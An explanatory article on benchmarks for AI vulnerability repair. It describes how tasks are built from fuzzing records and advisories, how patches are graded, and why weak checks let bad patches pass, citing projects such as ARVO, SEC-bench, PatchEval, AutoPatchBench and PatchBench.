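# Benchmarks of vulnerability repair by language models, and how to read pass rates on small subsets

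## What is a vulnerability-repair benchmark?

A vulnerability-repair benchmark is a set of programs with known security flaws and automatic checks for whether each flaw has been fixed. A language model receives one program at a time and submits a change to the program's code. The change passes or fails the checks, and the published result is the share of tasks that passed.

Interest in these benchmarks comes from a backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government count of 40,009 newly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2024, 38% more than the year before. AI has since made flaws easier to find than to fix. The AI company Anthropic reported finding 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software, of which 97 had been patched by May 22, 2026, according to Gatti Pinheiro's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*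 (2026).

### The basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner does not allow. Under the definition in the CVE Program's *Terminology*, exploiting the flaw must harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by letting a stranger read a customer database. The CVE Program maintains the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE, has an identifying number so that people can refer to the same flaw. CVE-2016-5321 is a flaw in LibTIFF, a library for processing TIFF images.

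A CWE is a category in the standard list of types of software weakness, and many CVEs can fall under one CWE. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program builds a database command from text that a user typed. MITRE's entry, *CWE-89*, gives the example of a program that looks up items belonging to the logged-in user. An attacker searches for `name' OR 'a'='a`. The first quotation mark closes the search term, the rest becomes part of the command as a condition that is always true, and the database returns every user's items.

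A patch is a change to the source code. A sound patch for the lookup above would send the user's text to the database separately from the command. A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or small program that triggers a given vulnerability. The search string with the stray quotation mark is a PoC.

Many flaws in C and C++ corrupt memory without any visible effect, so a PoC alone may not reveal them. Benchmark builders therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program and reports an error when it misuses memory or behaves in an undefined way. The documentation of LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* gives the example of a four-line program that reserves memory for 100 integers, releases it and then reads from it. Without the sanitizer, the program might return a meaningless number instead of halting and printing the type of error (a use of memory after its release), the line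 of the bad read and the crash stack (the chain of functions running at that moment).

An agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. It needs a harness, the software that supplies the task, tools, time limit and working environment. Gatti Pinheiro's harness, for example, let a model list, read, search and edit files and run Python tests for at most 20 turns, without command-line access. A score measures the model and the harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this point about agent tests in general.

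The pass rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number of tasks scored. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) tested 12 models on 23 vulnerabilities, and the best model repaired 5, a pass rate of 21.7%.

### One task from start to finish

Meta (2025) introduced its benchmark AutoPatchBench with a toy C function that is short enough to follow through every step. The function copies whatever text it receives into a space of eight characters:

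```c
char buffer[8];
strcpy(buffer, input);
```

Nothing limits the length of the copy. A fuzzer, a program that feeds semi-random input to other software, eventually supplies a text longer than the buffer. The copy runs past the end of the buffer and the program crashes. The crash stack shows that the main program called `process_input`, which called the copying routine `strcpy`.

The model receives this crash stack and the source code of the functions in it. It has to work out that the missing length limit is the cause, and then rewrite the function. Meta's sample patch replaces the second line:

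```c
strncpy(buffer, input, sizeof(buffer) - 1);
buffer[sizeof(buffer) - 1] = '\0';
```

The program now copies at most seven characters and puts the end-of-text mark in the eighth place. The program is then rebuilt. A patch that does not compile is not tested further, and Meta's own patch generator returns the error message to the model for another try. If the build succeeds, the harness runs the input that caused the original crash. The program no longer crashes, so the task counts as a pass under the simplest grading rule.

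In this toy case, a nine-character text used to crash the program and now loses its last two characters without warning. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the program is for, which the crash report does not include. AutoPatchBench therefore adds further fuzzing and a comparison with the reference fix, the patch that the benchmark treats as correct.

Tasks from real projects follow the same steps, with more code and more ways to fail. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), built from C and C++ projects, gives the agent a description of the vulnerability, the whole codebase and a working PoC. The harness applies the patch, compiles the project and runs the PoC, and the agent passes the task if the sanitizer reports no error. Python programs rarely corrupt memory, so Gatti Pinheiro's benchmark uses a hidden security test that fails on the flawed version and passes on the maintainers'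 fixed one. It also runs the project's regression tests, which check that old behaviour still works.

One of these runs concerned CVE-2026-40864, a flaw in JupyterHub's protection against requests forged by other websites. The model GPT-5.4 mini received a report of what an attacker could do, without a file name. It found the right file and identified that the protection exempted too many requests, but it removed the wrong exemption. Every regression test passed, but the hidden security test failed, so the task counted as a fail.

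### Repair compared with writing, finding and exploiting

A repair task starts from a flaw that someone has already confirmed and usually classified. Three related tasks have different starting points, and scores on them cannot be converted into repair scores.

Repairing a vulnerability differs from writing secure code from scratch because the model is given a flawed version to fix. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compared the two tasks. The researchers had OpenAI's early Codex models write a small database function, kept the working versions that contained an SQL injection vulnerability, and asked the same models to repair them. Of the functions written from scratch, 93.6% were free of the flaw, compared with 29.6% of the repairs. For a memory error in C, the figures were 4.4% and 2.2%. The repair prompts included the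 faulty code as a comment, and the researchers concluded that the contents of the prompt needed further study. The models are long obsolete, but the experiment shows that the two rates can differ widely on the same function.

Detection means determining whether a flaw exists and where it is. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026), from researchers at Cisco, Yale and Carnegie Mellon, gives a model only a type of weakness and an unfamiliar repository, and the model must name the files responsible. The best system tested scored 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed files and wrongly named ones. In 38.4% of the 500 tasks, no model named a correct file. An agent given a crash report can skip much of that search, so a high repair score earned with crash reports is weak evidence of how well the agent would do without them.

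Exploitation means using a flaw in an attack. A step towards it is reproduction, which means producing an input that triggers the flaw, called a proof of concept (PoC). CyberGym, with 1,507 tasks, mainly tests reproduction. SEC-bench tests both reproduction and repair on the same vulnerabilities. In mid-2025, the best agents produced a working PoC for 18.0% of them and a passing patch for 34.0%. The gap may be partly because agents were given the PoC for the repair task but had to produce it themselves for the reproduction task.

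### One function or a whole repository

Repair tasks come in two forms. In the first, which Wei and colleagues call patch generation with a location oracle, the model sees the vulnerable function or functions and only has to write the fix. In the second, end-to-end patch generation, the model receives the repository and must also find the vulnerable code.

How much that adds depends on the flaw. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a hard case, CVE-2022-1276, in the mruby implementation of the Ruby language. When a Ruby call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a single array. For one kind of assignment, the compiler compared the count with 14 instead of 13, so it skipped the packing. The program crashed only later, when the part of mruby that executes compiled code treated an ordinary value as the address of an array. The crash stack lists functions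 from that part, but the mistake is in the compiler, in a different file. A model that sees only the functions on the crash stack cannot write the maintainers' fix, however well it programs.

Meta's basic patch generator extracted its code from the crash stack and could change only one function. Meta therefore ran it on AutoPatchBench-Lite, which contains the 113 of AutoPatchBench's 136 tasks in which the cause of the crash lies within a single function. This subset suited the tool, but it is easier than the full benchmark.

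### From code completion to agents

The 2021 study by Pearce and colleagues uses only the first form. Its models could only continue a text, not open files or run anything. The researchers therefore gave them the start of a source file, put the faulty lines in a comment after the word "BUG", wrote "FIXED" and let the models continue. "Zero-shot" in the title means that nobody had trained the models specifically for repair.

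Together the models repaired every synthetic and hand-made scenario. A program counted as repaired if at least one candidate patch worked. For seven hand-written programs, the models produced 10,000 candidate patches, of which 2,796 worked.

The researchers then took 12 real vulnerabilities from three C libraries and used the developers' patches to tell the models where to edit. In 19,600 attempts, the models produced 982 patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, covering 8 of the 12 flaws. Some of these patches were good. In CVE-2016-5321, a flaw in LibTIFF, a loop ran once for each colour sample that the image declared, even if the program had reserved room for fewer. One Codex model added the missing upper limit in a patch equivalent to the developers'. For two of the eight flaws, however, the researchers read the passing patches and judged them unreasonable, and they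 suspected that the same was true of most of the patches that had passed.

Better tests required vulnerabilities that anyone could reproduce. *Vul4J* (2022) supplied 79 in Java, each with its patch and a test that demonstrates the vulnerability. *ARVO* (2024) supplied more than 6,000 in C and C++ that researchers can rebuild in both the vulnerable and the fixed state. Other benchmarks, including AutoPatchBench, draw tasks from ARVO.

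Repository tasks for agents followed in 2025, and scores have risen quickly since. Lee and colleagues reported 34.0% on SEC-bench, the best result at the time. In September 2026, Shen and colleagues measured 97.3% on an enlarged SEC-bench for GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding agent, which is also named Codex but has little in common with the 2021 models. They doubted that this score showed robust repair, so they built PatchBench to test whether it did.

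### Benchmarks with the same or similar names

Three benchmarks share the name CVE-Bench. The largest, by Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025), has 509 CVEs that agents must repair. The second, *CVE-Bench* (2025), has 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, and agents attack the applications instead of repairing them. The third, by Gatti Pinheiro (2026), tests repair on 20 CVEs in Python projects. Lee and colleagues mark the first two with a star and a spade to distinguish them.

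*CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a score of 90.0% on CVE-Bench from OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. That score is the rate of successful attacks. A reader who mistook it for a result on the repair benchmark by Wang, Liu and Xiao, also called CVE-Bench, where the best agent scored 21% in 2025, would conclude without evidence that models had become much better at repairing vulnerabilities.

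PatchEval, PatchBench and AutoPatchBench are likewise separate projects, with different tasks and grading rules. A benchmark's size can also change while its name stays the same. SEC-bench began with 200 tasks, and the version in *AgenticRepair* (2026) has 300, including 100 added from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software.

| Benchmark or pool | Year | Languages | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
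| *Vul4J* | 2022 | Java | 79 |
| *ARVO* (pool of vulnerabilities) | 2024 | C, C++ | more than 6,000 |
| CVE-Bench for repair, by Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Java, JavaScript, Python, PHP | 509 |
| AutoPatchBench, by Meta | 2025 | C, C++ | 136 (Lite subset: 113) |
| SEC-bench, by Lee and colleagues | 2025 | C, C++ | 200, later 300 |
| VulnRepairEval, by Wang and colleagues | 2025 | Python | 23 |
| PatchEval, by Wei and colleagues | 2025 | Go, JavaScript, Python | 1,000, of which 230 can be run |
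| CVE-Bench for repair, by Gatti Pinheiro | 2026 | Python | 20 |
| PatchBench, by Shen and colleagues | 2026 | C, C++ | 213 |

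## Where do the tasks come from, and what gets left out?

A task that a harness can run needs an old version of the program that still builds, an input or test that triggers the flaw, and a reference fix that prevents this. Few catalogued vulnerabilities come with all three. Benchmark builders assemble them from automated testing records or public advisories, sometimes using AI agents, or have experts plant new flaws in existing software. Most candidates never become tasks, and some kinds of vulnerability drop out far more often than others.

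### Crashes found by automated testing

Since 2016, Google's OSS-Fuzz has fuzzed more than 1,000 open-source projects. It compiles each project with sanitizers and files a report when the program crashes. For most projects, it then reruns the crashing input daily on the newest version and marks the flaw as fixed once the crash stops.

These records include a triggering input but often no working way to rebuild the old program. ImageMagick, an image-processing program, relies on 15 components whose interfaces keep changing, and old build scripts download files from addresses that no longer exist. *ARVO* describes a system that restores each component to its version at the time and replaces the dead addresses. The system reproduced 81 of 100 randomly sampled flaws, while OSS-Fuzz's own tool reproduced 37. ARVO reproduced 21 of the 24 sampled flaws in projects with five or more components, and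 OSS-Fuzz's tool reproduced none, so a collection built with OSS-Fuzz's tool would consist mostly of simple projects.

For each flaw, ARVO stores:

- the input that triggers the crash
- a packaged copy of the vulnerable version, which anyone can edit and recompile
- a similar copy of the fixed version
- the maintainers' patch.

OSS-Fuzz records only a range of commits (saved changes to the code) within which the crash stopped, so ARVO has to search that range for the patch. In one ImageMagick case, the range covered 14 commits and 83 files. ARVO builds a version from the middle of the range, runs it on the crashing input, keeps the half that must contain the fix, and repeats. The researchers checked samples by hand and estimate that 89.4% of the patches found this way are correct. Most of the wrong ones stopped the crash without repairing the flaw, for instance by changing the fuzzing setup.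 If a repair benchmark took its reference fixes from ARVO without checking them, about a tenth could therefore be wrong.

ARVO started from 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records and discarded 1,519 as faulty. Some of the crashes never recurred, and more than 300 still occurred in the latest version of the software. For one memory error, OSS-Fuzz had recorded an edit to a README file as the fix, but the real fix came nearly two years later. ARVO has reproduced 6,138 of the remaining 8,921 flaws. Some of the others are unfinished because some projects take hours to compile.

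ARVO also leaves out flaws that don't crash reliably on a stored input. This excludes many race conditions, in which the outcome depends on the exact timing of simultaneous operations, and logic flaws such as a missing permission check. When the researchers tried their method on 100 bug reports for the Linux kernel, 20 of the programs built and ran but did not crash in time, typically because of race conditions.

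Meta filtered the pool again for AutoPatchBench, keeping 136 of more than 5,000 ARVO flaws, or fewer than 3%. A flaw stayed in only if the reference fix changed C or C++ code outside the fuzzing setup, the vulnerable and fixed versions both built, the crash recurred every time with a usable crash stack, and the fix stopped the crash. Meta then fuzzed the fixed version and dropped the task if any new crash appeared. This last filter makes grading more reliable, but it makes projects with many other bugs less likely to appear in the benchmark.

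### Public advisories

Vulnerabilities in Python, JavaScript or Go seldom show up as memory crashes, so benchmark builders start from advisories, the published descriptions of known flaws. They follow the advisory's link to the commit that fixed the flaw, check out the version just before it, and rebuild the program. They also need a PoC, usually a test, which they run on both versions. The task is usable if the test fails before the fix and passes after it.

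To build PatchEval, Wei and colleagues started with 943 types of weakness (CWEs) and kept the 110 that had more than 100 CVEs each. They narrowed these to the 65 that applied to all three of the benchmark's languages and had at least ten CVEs with a public patch, then collected 1,000 CVEs of these types. Maintainers often mix a security fix with unrelated changes in one commit, so four security researchers cut each patch down to the lines that remove the vulnerability. Eight senior reviewers checked the results and had 103 patches revised.

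The largest loss came from requiring a working PoC. Public PoCs existed for 442 of the 1,000 CVEs, and the team got 192 of them to work, allowing two hours for each. Many of the others failed because nobody had fully documented the software environment. The team tried to write PoCs for the remaining 558 CVEs under the same time limit and succeeded for 38. That left 230 runnable tasks, which came from 43% of the CVEs with a public PoC and 7% of those without one. These tasks cover 39 of the 65 weakness types that were present before this step.

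Wang and colleagues lost a larger share of their candidates when they built VulnRepairEval. They started with 449 Python CVEs, choosing Python because its environments are easier to set up, and dropped one while cleaning the data. An automated search of the references in the US National Vulnerability Database produced 2,493 links. A language model sorted the linked pages by whether they contained complete attack code, a detailed description or only a summary. The researchers found complete code for 109 CVEs, and running it revealed only one false positive. The finished benchmark has only 23 tasks. Wang and colleagues write that their design "favors rigor and reproducibility over scale", but they do not explain this last cut, so readers cannot tell which kinds of flaw it favoured.

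Public exploit code is rare. Lee and colleagues cite a count of 75,807 CVEs, of which 4.2% had public exploit code within a year. Any benchmark that depends on such code therefore draws on a small and unusual subset of CVEs.

### Construction by AI agents

For SEC-bench, Lee and colleagues gave much of this work to language models. Their software first collected 38,201 entries from OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. It found sufficiently detailed bug reports for 4,836 of them, and 898 of those came with a sanitizer report. Three agents then worked on each candidate in turn:

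1. A builder agent compiles the old version and resolves any errors.
2. An exploiter agent extracts a PoC from the bug report, or writes one if the report has none that works.
3. A fixer agent picks the security-related changes out of the maintainers' commits, or writes its own patch if no official one works.

A fourth agent checks each result and sends poor work back.

Of the 898 candidates, 200 became tasks. The builder succeeded on 81.7% of the candidates, the exploiter on 39.4% of those the builder completed, and the fixer on 69.2% of those the exploiter completed. These rates imply that about 165 candidates failed at the build, 445 at the PoC and 90 at the fix. The success rate also varied greatly between projects. The agents produced 21 tasks from 34 candidates in mruby, but only 2 from 48 in PHP, which has a much larger and more tangled codebase. Four projects (gpac, ImageMagick, mruby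 and LibreDWG) supply 115 of the 200 tasks, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it handles those four.

The reported cost was $0.87 per task, but two of the researchers still had to inspect every task. They deleted patches that developers had posted in the bug reports, compared the agents' fixes with the official ones, and corrected 17 tasks in which the patch did not apply or did not work.

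The choice of agents also affects which flaws enter the benchmark. From the same 50 candidates, the team of agents used by Lee and colleagues produced 13 tasks, while a single agent produced 7. SEC-bench therefore lacks flaws that the models of early 2025 could not reproduce. Some of these may also be hard for a model to repair, although nobody has tested that.

### Flaws written by experts

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which AI systems had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final of August 2025, which had 63 vulnerabilities in 48 scored challenges, based on 24 C and Java projects. The organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand and modelled them on past ones, so that the language models could not have seen them in training. According to *PatchIsland*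 (2026), the organisers checked the submitted patches by hand after the competition.

Experts who plant a flaw do not have to get an old version running or search for a PoC, and they can choose which weaknesses to include. The 63 flaws covered 34 CWE types, including command injection as well as memory errors. But the flaws had to be reachable by automated testing. The organisers did not score five further challenges, which lacked the entry points a fuzzer needs to feed in input.

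Planted flaws may not resemble real ones. *ARVO* raises this doubt about the problems in an earlier DARPA contest. In AIxCC, 30 of the 63 flaws were in a marked code change of 163 to 1,407 lines, so the systems knew roughly where to look. Maintainers who receive a report about old code often don't have that hint.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported that the seven finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. It first gave the total number planted as 70, later corrected to 63, which raises the share patched from 61% to 68%. The teams also found 18 real vulnerabilities, which neither percentage includes.

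### Twenty tasks built by one person

Gatti Pinheiro built CVE-Bench without a research team. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* describes its 20 CVEs, which come from 18 Python projects, including the image library Pillow and the video downloader yt-dlp. Gatti Pinheiro took them from the GitHub Advisory Database, which links each CVE to the commit that fixed it. The flaws belong to 15 CWE categories, and their severity scores range from 2.1 to 9.8 on a ten-point scale. All date from late 2025 and early 2026, and 16 became public after March 2026, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

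Gatti Pinheiro excluded three kinds of candidate:

- repositories that hold many projects at once
- fixes that also change code in a compiled language
- fixes that require major changes to a program's interfaces.

These exclusions kept the work manageable, but Gatti Pinheiro acknowledges that they tilt the set towards small fixes within a single project. About half of the tasks involve injection or similar flaws. No task requires a change to a communication protocol, a coordinated fix across several services or a new database structure.

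Gatti Pinheiro originally planned to use the maintainers' own tests, but many fixes came without any. Writing tests by hand was slow, so Gatti Pinheiro gave the language model Claude Sonnet the advisory, the vulnerable code and the fix, and had it write a security test for each task. Each test had to fail before the fix and pass after it. A test can meet this requirement and still reject a sound patch that differs from the official fix, and Gatti Pinheiro later had to correct five tests that did so. The check is also reliable only if the maintainers fixed the flaw properly, and Gatti Pinheiro came across some incomplete official fixes while collecting candidates.

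The environments were as difficult to set up as the tests. Some projects needed a database or a network connection, and some had thousands of regression tests while others had few, but all had to run in the same kind of isolated container. The harness limited the agent to 20 turns and denied it command-line access, which agents can use to look up the official fix. It copied in the hidden security test only after the last turn.

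Each task comes with three alternative descriptions:

| Description | What the agent receives | What it has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The published advisory, which may or may not name the file and function | How the described flaw maps onto the code |
| Diagnose | A report of what an attacker can do, with no file, function or code | Where the flaw is and how to fix it |
| Locate | The file and function, with at most a hint of the problem | What is wrong with that code |

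In the locate version of a task from Glances, a system-monitoring tool, the agent is told the file and the function name, `normalize()`, and must notice that the code allows SQL injection. Five models each attempted all 20 tasks under all three descriptions, for a total of 300 runs. Each model therefore has 60 results, but they come from only 20 vulnerabilities.

Cost limited the size of the study. Gatti Pinheiro had planned to use a larger set and more models, but spent nearly $100, about five times the budget, and dropped Anthropic's models because they were too expensive.

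### What the surviving tasks have in common

In the projects that published their counts, few candidates became tasks. The shares in the table are not directly comparable, because the starting pools differ. PatchEval's 1,000 CVEs, for example, had already passed a filter for public patches.

| Benchmark or pool | Candidates | Survivors | Share | Largest known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARVO | 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records | 6,138 | 59% | 2,783 not reproduced, or not yet |
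| AutoPatchBench | more than 5,000 ARVO flaws | 136 | under 3% | only the total is known |
| PatchEval | 1,000 CVEs | 230 | 23% | 770 without a working PoC |
| VulnRepairEval | 449 CVEs | 23 | 5% | 339 without complete public attack code |
| SEC-bench | 38,201 database entries | 200 | 0.5% | 33,365 without an adequate bug report |

The most common obstacle to turning a vulnerability into a task is getting a working trigger, so benchmarks over-represent well-documented and easily reproduced flaws. In PatchEval, 192 of the 230 runnable tasks (83%) had a public proof of concept from the start, compared with 44% of the original 1,000 CVEs.

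The fixes are also small. In PatchEval, 202 of the 230 reference fixes change a single file. SEC-bench's fixes average 17.3 lines, about half the 32.8-line average in SWE-bench, a benchmark of ordinary software bugs. Selection explains only part of this. Among ARVO's thousands of flaws, which weren't selected by size, the median patch adds six lines and removes two, and earlier research also found that security fixes tend to be short. Gatti Pinheiro's exclusions, however, did remove larger fixes directly.

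A model that passes every task in such a benchmark has therefore shown that it can repair the kinds of vulnerability that the benchmark's filters keep. Its pass rate does not estimate how often it would repair catalogued vulnerabilities in general, and adding more tasks through the same filters would not change that.

The builders argue that a task can't be graded reliably unless it can be run. Wei and colleagues tested the alternative of having a language model compare each patch with the reference fix. These judges agreed with the test results in 76% to 81% of cases. One judge approved a patch for the monitoring software Grafana that did not compile. When two judges assessed GPT-4.1's patches for all 1,000 CVEs, one accepted 160 and the other 254. With errors that large, it is reasonable to give up 770 tasks for dependable results on the other 230.

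The judges' verdicts also give a rough indication of whether the runnable tasks are easier than the rest. Wei and colleagues had both judges assess the patches of three models. The judges accepted 13% to 20% of the patches on the 230 runnable tasks and 16% to 25% on the full 1,000, with a higher rate on the full set for every model and both judges. The judges are too unreliable to settle the question, but these results don't support the assumption that the tasks lost during construction were harder.

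## How is a patch graded, and which bad patches pass?

The harness passes or fails each submitted patch according to a grading rule, which is the full set of checks and conventions it applies. A false pass is a patch that satisfies the rule but leaves the flaw in place or breaks the program. Weak rules produce many false passes. When Shen and colleagues graded the patches of 11 agents on PatchBench, the average score was 83.1% with the original PoC alone and 45.3% with a stricter set of checks.

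### The checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What a pass shows | A bad patch that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Textual similarity to the reference fix | The patch looks like the accepted one | One that edits the right line but gets a number wrong |
| Build | The program compiles | One that deletes the vulnerable feature |
| Original PoC | The known attack no longer works | One that blocks only that input |
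| Further PoCs found by fuzzing | Related attacks also fail | One that also rejects valid input |
| Regression tests | Behaviour that the project already tested still works | One that breaks untested behaviour |
| Developer's tests (added by the maintainers with their fix) | The program does what the maintainers tested after fixing it | One that goes wrong on inputs missing from those tests |
| Comparison with the reference-fixed program | Both versions give the same results on many inputs | One that differs only on inputs nobody tried |
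| Human review | An expert believes the cause is gone | One whose mistake the expert overlooks |

The order is approximate. A PoC can show that the flaw is still there, and a regression test can show that the patch broke something else, so neither can replace the other.

Researchers can measure how similar a patch is to the maintainers' fix without running the program, so they can use similarity to grade patches for vulnerabilities that nobody can reproduce. But a patch can closely resemble the fix without repairing the flaw. In the mruby flaw CVE-2022-1276, for example, a patch that replaced the compiler's wrong number with another wrong number would look almost identical to the maintainers' fix and repair nothing. Shen and colleagues, who built a similarity measure to detect memorised patches, warn that a high score does not mean a patch is correct.

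A successful build doesn't show that a patch fixed the flaw, since the vulnerable program also compiled. Many benchmarks therefore test patches with the original PoC. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* and found that SEC-bench, ARVO and the older ExtractFix collection judge a patch only by whether one input still triggers a sanitizer report. VulnRepairEval, by Wang and colleagues, uses a similar rule for Python. It runs the exploit against a vulnerable copy and a patched copy in separate containers, so that the patch is the only difference.

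Some researchers run the PoC more carefully. Le and colleagues run each one ten times because some flaws, such as race conditions, cause a crash only on some runs. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a test in which the PoC must work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches in its trial passed, but the paper warns that this result does not measure correctness in general. Such precautions make it more certain that the patch stopped this PoC, but they do not test other inputs.

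Other inputs often get through. *P2Patch* (2026) presents a repair system that tries to attack every accepted patch. On 101 CVEs in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacks got past an accepted patch in 41% of runs.

Regression tests are useful only where a project has them and they cover the right code. *ExploreRepair* (2026) found both a PoC and a suite of unit tests (tests of small parts of a program) for 176 of PatchEval's 230 runnable tasks. Even tests with good coverage can miss bad patches. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) reports a manual review of 84 patches for ordinary Java bugs, generated by tools that predate language models. All 84 had passed the available tests, but the reviewers judged only 11 correct.

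Papers use different names for these results. In *ExploreRepair*, a "plausible" patch is one that stops the PoC. In *PatchIsland*, it must also pass the project's functional tests. *ExploreRepair* also reports a "repair success rate" for both PatchEval and a set of C and C++ flaws. On PatchEval, a successful patch must pass the PoC check and the unit tests, but the C and C++ set has no unit tests, so a patch there only has to pass the PoC check.

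### Why adding a check can only lower the score

A patch passes only if it passes every check in the rule. Give each check a value of 1 if the patch passes it and 0 if it fails. Multiplying the values gives 1 for a patch that passes everything and 0 for any other. For n tasks and K checks:

```
pass rate = (1/n) × sum over tasks of (check 1 × check 2 × ... × check K)
```

When a patch must pass every check, adding another can only turn passes into failures, so the pass rate for a fixed set of patches either falls or stays the same. This may not hold if an agent can run the new check while it works, because it may write different patches.

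The pass rates of two separate checks are not enough to calculate the share of patches that pass both. If 80% of patches pass one check and 70% pass the other, the share that passes both could be anything from 50% to 70%, depending on how many patches fail both.

### PHP: a patch that rejects valid calls

PHP's function `range()` returns a list of values between two limits. Bug GH-13094 was in the code that decides whether the limits are numbers or strings. PHP represents each type by an internal number, and the code added the two type numbers together:

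```c
start_type + end_type < 2 * IS_STRING
```

If the sum of the two limits' type numbers was below twice the number for a string, the code treated both limits as numeric. Otherwise it treated both as strings. The code could therefore treat a numeric limit as a string when the other limit's type had a higher number than a string. PHP then read string data from a value that was not a string, and crashed.

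Le and colleagues compare two patches for this bug. The maintainers' patch replaces the sum with a direct check of the types. The other, more defensive patch keeps the sum, checks the types just before PHP reads the string data, and raises an error if either limit is not a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing regression tests.

The two patches differ on calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`. PHP is supposed to accept this call, convert the string to a number and return a numeric list. The maintainers' patch does so, but the defensive patch rejects the call with an error. The maintainers added a test of this call with their fix, so a benchmark that includes that test fails the defensive patch. A benchmark that uses only the PoC and the older tests passes both.

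### mruby: a patch that leaves the flaw in place

The defensive PHP patch removes the memory error, but an agent's patch for mruby passed the PoC check and left the program vulnerable. The mruby compiler failed to pack a long list of arguments into an array. The agent added a check at the place of the crash that the value was an array, which stopped the reported crash but left the compiler bug in place.

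Shen and colleagues describe two flaws in the patch. The reported crash occurred when a program assigned to part of a string. The agent had protected only one of the routines that read arguments, so a similar assignment to part of an array still made mruby read memory outside the permitted area. The new check also succeeded when the first argument was itself an array, and mruby then used that array's contents as if they were the whole list of arguments. The result was wrong, but the program did not crash, so the sanitizer reported nothing.

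A PoC that used an array instead of a string would have exposed the remaining memory error. The silent wrong result is harder to catch because the grader needs the correct result for comparison. One way to get it is to run the reference-fixed program on the same input.

### AutoPatchBench: comparing internal values

Meta built such a comparison into AutoPatchBench. A patch must first build, stop the original PoC and survive ten minutes of fuzzing. A script then runs the patched program and the reference-fixed program on inputs from fuzzing, using a debugger to read their internal values. Because the model may have edited a different function from the maintainers, the script looks for the closest point in the chain of function calls that leads to both edits, and compares the arguments, return values and local variables just above it.

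The method needs several conventions to work at all:

- If both programs run out of time, the script counts them as equivalent.
- It runs each input three times and ignores values that change between runs.
- It ignores fields with "build" or "time" in their names, which had caused false alarms.

In some tasks, the PoC never reached the code that the maintainers had changed, so the script had nothing to compare.

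Meta tried the rule on the 113 tasks of AutoPatchBench-Lite with models from early 2025. Each model produced a patch that built and stopped the crash for about 60% of the tasks, but only 5% to 11% had a patch that also passed fuzzing and the comparison. These models are obsolete, so the percentages no longer describe what AI can do, but they show how much the later checks lowered the pass rate.

Meta also had security experts read 44 patches by the model Llama 4 Maverick that had survived fuzzing. The experts accepted only 5. Those 5 also passed the automatic comparison, but so did 7 that the experts had rejected. More than half of the 12 patches that passed the whole automatic rule were therefore wrong.

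Shen and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that the comparison may reject good patches. Two programs can produce the same output but have different internal values. For example, one patch might shorten an overlong text as soon as it arrives, and another just before the program uses it. In Meta's sample, the comparison rejected none of the five patches that the experts had accepted, but five is too few to settle the question. Shen and colleagues also argue that ordinary fuzzing explores the program broadly and seldom finds other ways to trigger the flaw being patched.

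### PatchBench: comparing outputs

PatchBench, published in September 2026, addresses both objections. It compares final outputs instead of internal values, and it searches for further PoCs near the original one. Shen and colleagues prepared the 213 tasks as follows:

1. A directed fuzzer starts from the original PoC, follows the same path through the program and then branches off. An ordinary fuzzer then explores more widely. Each runs for ten minutes.
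2. The researchers run the resulting inputs on the vulnerable program and on the reference-fixed program. Inputs that trigger the reported crash only in the vulnerable program become further PoCs. Inputs that crash neither program become the harmless inputs.

The directed fuzzer found a median of 33 new PoCs per vulnerability, compared with 4 for the ordinary one. An agent's patch then has to meet two conditions. Under the security condition, none of the PoCs may trigger a sanitizer error. The semantic condition concerns normal behaviour and has three parts:

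- Harmless inputs must not trigger sanitizer errors.
- The output on harmless inputs must match that of the reference-fixed program. Depending on the task, the output might be a decoded value or a generated file.
- The patched program must pass every unit test that the reference-fixed program passes.

The researchers ran each input three times on the program with the reference fix and discarded inputs whose output varied. They checked every reference fix by hand, removed unrelated changes and dropped tasks in which the official fix missed the cause.

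The 11 agents combine language models with Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source harness OpenHands, or one of the top three systems from the AIxCC competition (Atlantis, Buttercup or RoboDuck). A task counts as solved if the patch meets both conditions.

| Agent | Stops original PoC | Meets security condition | Meets semantic condition | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
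| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 62.0% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 64.8% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% |
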